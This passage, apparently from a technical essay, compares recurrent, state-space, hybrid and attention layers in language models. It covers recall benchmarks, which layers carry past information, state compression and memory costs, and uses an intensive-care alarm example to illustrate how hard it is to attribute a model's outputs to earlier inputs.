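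The evidence for a gap in recall first came from copying and lookup tasks, which *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) still uses as basic tests. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) summarises the early results. Jelassi and co-authors (2024) showed by proof and experiment that state space models have difficulty copying text exactly. *Zoology* (Simran Arora and co-authors, 2024) compared attention with gated convolutions, another substitute that needs less computation, and traced most of the difference in performance to associative recall, which means looking up a value that appeared earlier with a given key.

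Newer recurrent layers have narrowed the gap with attention. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that only Transformers and a recurrent design called Based fully solved associative recall. Mamba and DeltaNet came close, while two older designs, H3 and Hyena, failed. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent layers on artificial sequences with distractors. Gates that let a layer forget quickly helped recall, but attention stayed ahead. Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute its lead to a memory that grows with the sequence.

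Shrinking the state can also lower accuracy. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) compressed the state of a trained recurrent model with 1.3 billion parameters from 48 MiB to 12 MiB. On lookup questions with four choices, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 60.4%. An older method, which drops some entries of the keys and queries, lowered it to 33.2% at the same size, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained with a 12 MiB state from the start might do better than either compressed version, since the original model had learned to use all 48 MiB.

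### Recurrent, hybrid and attention models compared

In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) used the same recipe to train recurrent models, hybrids and a Transformer, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text. Their own recurrent layer refines the delta rule, in which a single write strength $\beta$ sets both how much old content a write erases and how much new content it adds. Gated DeltaNet-2 has a separate gate for each, with one number per entry of the key or value vector. The hybrid version adds sliding-window attention over about the last 2,000 tokens.

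The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last three rows, the model has to find an item hidden in a longer text.

| Test | Recurrent only | Hybrid | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense tests, average | 53.1 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| Recall from real documents, average | 29.9 | 42.3 | 38.1 |
| One item among similar ones, 2,000 tokens | 51.4 | 84.6 | 66.6 |
| Single item, 4,000 tokens | 100.0 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
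| Single item, 8,000 tokens | 97.8 | 27.4 | 0.0 |

The researchers cut the real documents to 2,000 tokens, so the hybrid's window covered nearly all of each one. Under those conditions, stored records raised recall by 12.4 points. The gain varied a lot between datasets. On FDA, where the model extracts facts from documents, the recurrent model scored 20.0% and the hybrid 54.7%. On TriviaQA they scored 61.4% and 62.4%, perhaps because a model can answer many trivia questions from what it learned in training.

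On the longer texts with a single hidden item, the recurrent model scored far higher than the hybrid. The hybrid's attention window holds only the last 2,000 tokens, about half of a 4,000-token text and a quarter of an 8,000-token one. The hybrid's scores at those lengths, 55.2% and 27.4%, are close to those shares. Hybrids built with five other types of recurrent layer showed the same pattern. At 8,000 tokens, all six hybrids scored between 22.4% and 27.4%, although the same recurrent layers without attention scored between 27.8% and 97.8%.

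It seems that the hybrids found the item only when it was inside the window. Their recurrent layers could probably have learned to carry it further, but they had little reason to, because the window was enough for much of the training text. (The Transformer trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, which may explain why it scored zero at 8,000 but doesn't explain the 51.2% at 4,000.)

If the doctor's network kept exact records of only the last 24 hours, its records at hour 40 would start at hour 17. The fall in blood pressure at hour 12 could still affect the alarm through the recurrent state, or through later records that contain traces of it, but the doctor would have no record of hour 12 to delete.

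Another experiment by Hatamizadeh and colleagues shows a trade-off within recurrent layers. They removed the step in which a write first subtracts what the state already returns for its key, so that each write only adds to a decaying memory. This would make attribution somewhat easier, because an event that contributes positively to an output could no longer also lower that output by selectively erasing earlier events. It could still lower the output through the decay, which depends on the input. The average on common-sense tests fell only from 53.1% to 52.6%, but accuracy on one of the hidden-item tests, which measure recall, fell from 89.8% to 72.1%.

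### Summary judgements

A summary can take up far less space than the events it summarizes. A network needs only a running total and a count to report a patient's average blood pressure, however long the stay. A blended state can hold both, and keeping every reading would not make the average more accurate.

A recurrent layer has an advantage in computing some summaries. It can track the parity of a string with a single bit of memory, which it updates as it reads. Steifer proves that attention layers of fixed depth and limited precision can compute parity only by first writing out intermediate text, whose length must grow at least as a power of the input length. A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can solve a task that combines parity with looking up a bit, without intermediate text, because the recurrent layer tracks the parity while the attention layers look up the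 bit.

Common-sense questions and ordinary text prediction also seldom depend on one exact item from far back. The recurrent-only version of Gated DeltaNet-2 scored slightly higher than the Transformer on common-sense tests. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 15.9, compared with 19.2 for the Transformer and 15.6 for the hybrid. A single set of models isn't enough to conclude that blending improves prediction, but here the recurrent-only model did no worse than the Transformer.

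Predicting whether a patient will die is probably more like summarizing past inputs than looking up a specific one. That would fit the clinical results, where designs with separate records and ordinary recurrent networks performed about equally well.

### Hybrid models in 2026

Recent open hybrid models usually have far more recurrent layers than attention layers. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, a ratio of 3 to 1. Nemotron-H-4B-Instruct has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, the same 6 to 1 ratio as the older Zamba-2-7B. Qwen3-Next has 48 layers, alternating runs of Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in place of most of its attention layers.

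According to Lee and colleagues, hybrids often match or outperform models that use attention throughout. The larger hybrids also perform well in absolute terms. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured 97.6% for the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B on MATH-500, which contains competition problems, and 80.8% on GPQA Diamond, which contains very hard science questions. These scores don't isolate the effect of the recurrent layers, because there is no model that differs from Qwen3.8-27B only in its layers.

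Hatamizadeh and colleagues isolated the effect of the recurrent layers at a larger scale. They trained three hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active per token. Each model had a few layers with attention over the whole context, and the three differed only in their recurrent layers. The overall average was 60.1% with Mamba-2 layers and 62.7% with Gated DeltaNet-2 layers. On mathematics, the averages were 66.3% and 72.3%. So the recurrent layers affect the answers even when attention can reach every token, and an account of such a model that covers only its attention layers is incomplete.

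### Which layers carry the past

Lee and colleagues split each input into a context and a question, then blocked one of the two routes from the context to the question. In the attention-only condition, they reset the recurrent state at the boundary. In the recurrent-only condition, they blocked attention from the question to the context. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions correctly with both routes open, 20.2% with attention only and 5.1% with the recurrent state only.

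The model therefore relied mainly on attention, but the two restricted scores add up to only 25.3%. For at least 4.9% of the questions, the model was right only with both routes open. Neither route alone accounts for those answers, just as neither event alone accounted for the output in the gate-and-value example.

With attention only, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the context, and 46% on other questions. It kept 60% on questions that needed a single piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. These differences fit the division between exact recall and summary, although attention contributes a good deal to both.

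Even in the attention-only condition, the recurrent layers still operated within the context, so the records that attention read had already passed through layers that blend neighbouring and earlier tokens. A high score in this condition shows that the information came through stored records, but not that each record held information from only one token.

Other researchers have removed whole layers or single heads, which are units within a layer that each read the past with their own weights. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from three hybrids, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval was still almost perfect. They conclude that retrieval in these models depends exclusively on attention.

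Removing attention also changes the input to every later layer, so a score of zero shows only that the rest of the network can't retrieve the item without attention. The recurrent state may still hold a trace of it. Recurrent layers can also learn to retrieve, as the recurrent-only Gated DeltaNet-2 found 97.8% of single items in texts of 8,000 tokens. The division of labour probably arises when the two kinds of layers train together.

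Bick and colleagues use multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to describe how a few heads perform the retrieval. The model must answer with a letter, so it has to find the right option in the text and return its label. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, one head, which they call a gather head, condenses each option into the line break at its end. An aggregate head in the next layer then compares the four line breaks and gives by far the most weight to the one after the correct option.

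They pruned the model to its first 16 layers plus these two heads, one in each of the next two layers, and it scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either head lowered that score to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, while the average on tests of factual knowledge stayed at 39%. A log of the aggregate head's reads would list a line break, which has no content of its own, so finding out what the model read would also require tracing what the gather head put there.

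State space models develop the same two kinds of heads, but their smoother weights on past tokens make it harder to pick out a single token, and these models need more heads to do equally well. In hybrids trained from scratch, attention performs the aggregate role. If a recurrent layer does the gathering, the attention weights can show which summary the model used, but not which tokens went into it.

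*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports how concentrated retrieval is in a hybrid made from a trained Transformer. On a lookup task, disabling a single head brought accuracy below 0.7 for 11 of the 20 attention heads, but for only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Some concentration is expected because the method keeps the Transformer's most important retrieval heads. Still, an analyst who examined only attention would miss the five crucial recurrent heads.

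Small models don't always work this way. Arora and colleagues found that Transformers and Based store the association between a key and its value as they read the pair, whereas the other recurrent models seem to work it out only at the last position. Bick and colleagues think these results differ from their own because Arora and colleagues' models had at most three layers and were trained on artificial tasks. The difference matters for attribution because altering the internal state at the value's position may change a Transformer's answer but not Mamba's, even if both models used the pair and are equally accurate.

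Reading or removing attention heads can explain much of a hybrid's exact recall, but not what the recurrent layers pass on, which contributes more to ordinary text prediction. When Lee and colleagues disabled one kind of layer at a time in Qwen3.5, the loss on a lookup task rose by 5.3 without attention and by 1.5 without the recurrent layers. On books, it rose by 1.3 without attention and by 3.7 without the recurrent layers.

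One way to make these hybrids more accurate also makes their outputs harder to trace. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 30.2% to 34.6%, but its recurrent-only score stayed at about 5%. Lee and colleagues then added a second training pass in which attention couldn't reach the context, so the model had to rely on its recurrent state. With the same amount of computation, average accuracy rose by a further 3.9 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 for Nemotron-H. The gain was 8.0 points on datasets with longer contexts and only 0.2 on those with shorter ones. The model uses past inputs better because more of their information passes through the recurrent state, where it is blended together.

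### Confining the state to a few values

Instead of adding records, one can restrict the recurrent state until it is simple enough to read. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, give a network a short list of learned state vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$. At each step, the network computes a provisional state $u_t$ as usual, compares it with the list and replaces it with a mixture:

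$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i$$

At a very low temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight falls on one vector. A network without a separate memory cell, such as a GRU, then behaves like a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input.

This would make one of the doctor's tests very simple. She could replace hour 12, run the network for that hour only, and check which state it ends in. If the state is unchanged, hour 12 can't have affected any later output, and she needn't run the remaining 28 hours. But a network with ten states carries at most 3.3 bits from one hour to the next, so it loses nearly all information about the patient.

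The table shows error rates in per cent. The restricted networks are LSTMs with peepholes, whose gates also take the cell's content as input.

| Network | Film reviews | Handwritten digits, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Restricted, mixture of states | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Restricted, one state at a time | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Restricted, Gumbel-Softmax | 11.0 | 6.7 |

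Mixing the listed vectors improves accuracy on both tasks, but a mixture can take any value between them, so the network is no longer a simple machine with ten or a hundred states. Allowing only one state at a time lowers accuracy on reviews by about one percentage point and more than doubles the errors on digits.

Even the strict version leaves the LSTM's cell unrestricted, and the network moves its memory there. Wang and colleagues show this with strings of nested parentheses. The restricted network kept the number of open parentheses in the cell and used its visible state only to mark the string as acceptable or not. On strings with 10 to 20 levels of nesting and up to 200 characters, its error rate was 0.3%, compared with 34.1% for a plain LSTM, although neither had seen more than five levels in training. But the doctor would learn little about the count from a log of the visible states.

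Networks without a cell have no other place to store memory. On the digits, a restricted GRU had an error rate of 13.6% and a restricted plain recurrent network had 31.9%. Both were still learning when training ended, so the restriction may reduce accuracy less after longer training.

### Learning through a few recalled states

In *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018) propose a method that lets an LSTM look back at a few of its earlier states. The network stores a copy of its state at regular intervals, for example every tenth step. At each step it scores all the copies, selects the few with the highest scores and adds their weighted average to its current state.

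The model selects the two highest-scoring copies by subtracting the third-highest score from every score and setting negative results to zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0, and dividing by the total gives the selected copies weights of 0.625 and 0.375. During training, the error signal jumps directly to these copies and then runs back through only a few steps before each, instead of passing through the whole sequence.

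On a task where the network must repeat ten digits after 300 blank steps, sparse recall reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for an LSTM with ordinary training and 100% for an LSTM with attention to all its past states. When networks trained with 100 blank steps were tested with 400, accuracy was 75% for sparse recall, 21% for the ordinary LSTM and 20% for the LSTM with full attention.

On ordinary text, the sparse version did slightly worse than a fully trained LSTM. It needed 1.37 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, compared with the LSTM's 1.36, and 1.44 on Text8, compared with 1.42 (lower is better). Ke and colleagues write at one point that it outperforms the fully trained LSTM on Text8, but by their own figures it did worse. Results were mixed on images read pixel by pixel. The sparse version scored 64.5% on small colour photographs, above a Transformer's 62.2%, but 94.2%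 on shuffled digits, below the Transformer's 97.9%.

So short reads needn't reduce accuracy much, even though a network that makes a fully hard choice of slots is difficult to train. In fact, when the network attended to all the copies but kept the shortened error signal, its accuracy on the copying task fell to 40.5%. But for attribution, the design provides only a short list of recalled copies. Each copy is an LSTM state that blends everything before it, and the current state also reaches the output directly. If the network recalls its copy from hour 20, the doctor learns only that something in the first twenty hours may have mattered.

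### The cost of keeping every record

A recurrent head with keys of $d_k$ entries and values of $d_v$ entries stores $d_k d_v$ numbers, however long the sequence is. An attention head stores $t(d_k + d_v)$ numbers after $t$ tokens. The model that Wan and colleagues compressed has 24 layers with 8 heads each, and its keys and values have 256 entries each. At 32 bits per number, its state takes up the 48 MiB mentioned above.

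An attention model of the same shape that stored its keys and values at 16 bits would need 192 KiB of cache per token, or 48 MiB after 256 tokens and about 1.5 GiB after 8,000. Many models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between heads, and a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers needs only a quarter of the cache. In both cases, the cache still grows in proportion to the sequence length.

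The computation grows even faster. Attention makes about 32 million comparisons per head for 8,000 tokens and four times as many for 16,000, whereas a recurrent layer performs one update per token. In the tests by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the hybrid with a fixed window trained at 38,000 tokens per second on short sequences and 36,100 on the longest, while the Transformer slowed sharply.

A fixed state also takes up memory, because a server needs one for every user. Yao and colleagues report that a server running Qwen3.8-27B sets aside more memory for recurrent states than for the model's weights once it supports 70 simultaneous requests. Storing the states with fewer bits saves memory, but a rounding error in a blended state feeds into every later update. Rounding all entries to 8 bits in the usual way lowered the average score on seven reasoning tests from 80.6% to 71.9%, and 4 bits lowered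 it to 12.7%. About 6 bits per number were enough to keep the score at 80.6% when the longest-lasting parts of the state got more bits and the scales were fitted to its rows and columns.

In intensive care, the extra memory and computation for separate records hardly matter. Storing a key and a value of 64 numbers each for every hour of a 400-hour stay takes about 100 KiB per layer at 16 bits per number. The hospital already stores the measurements themselves, and a network that reads one vector an hour has plenty of time to compare it with 400 others.
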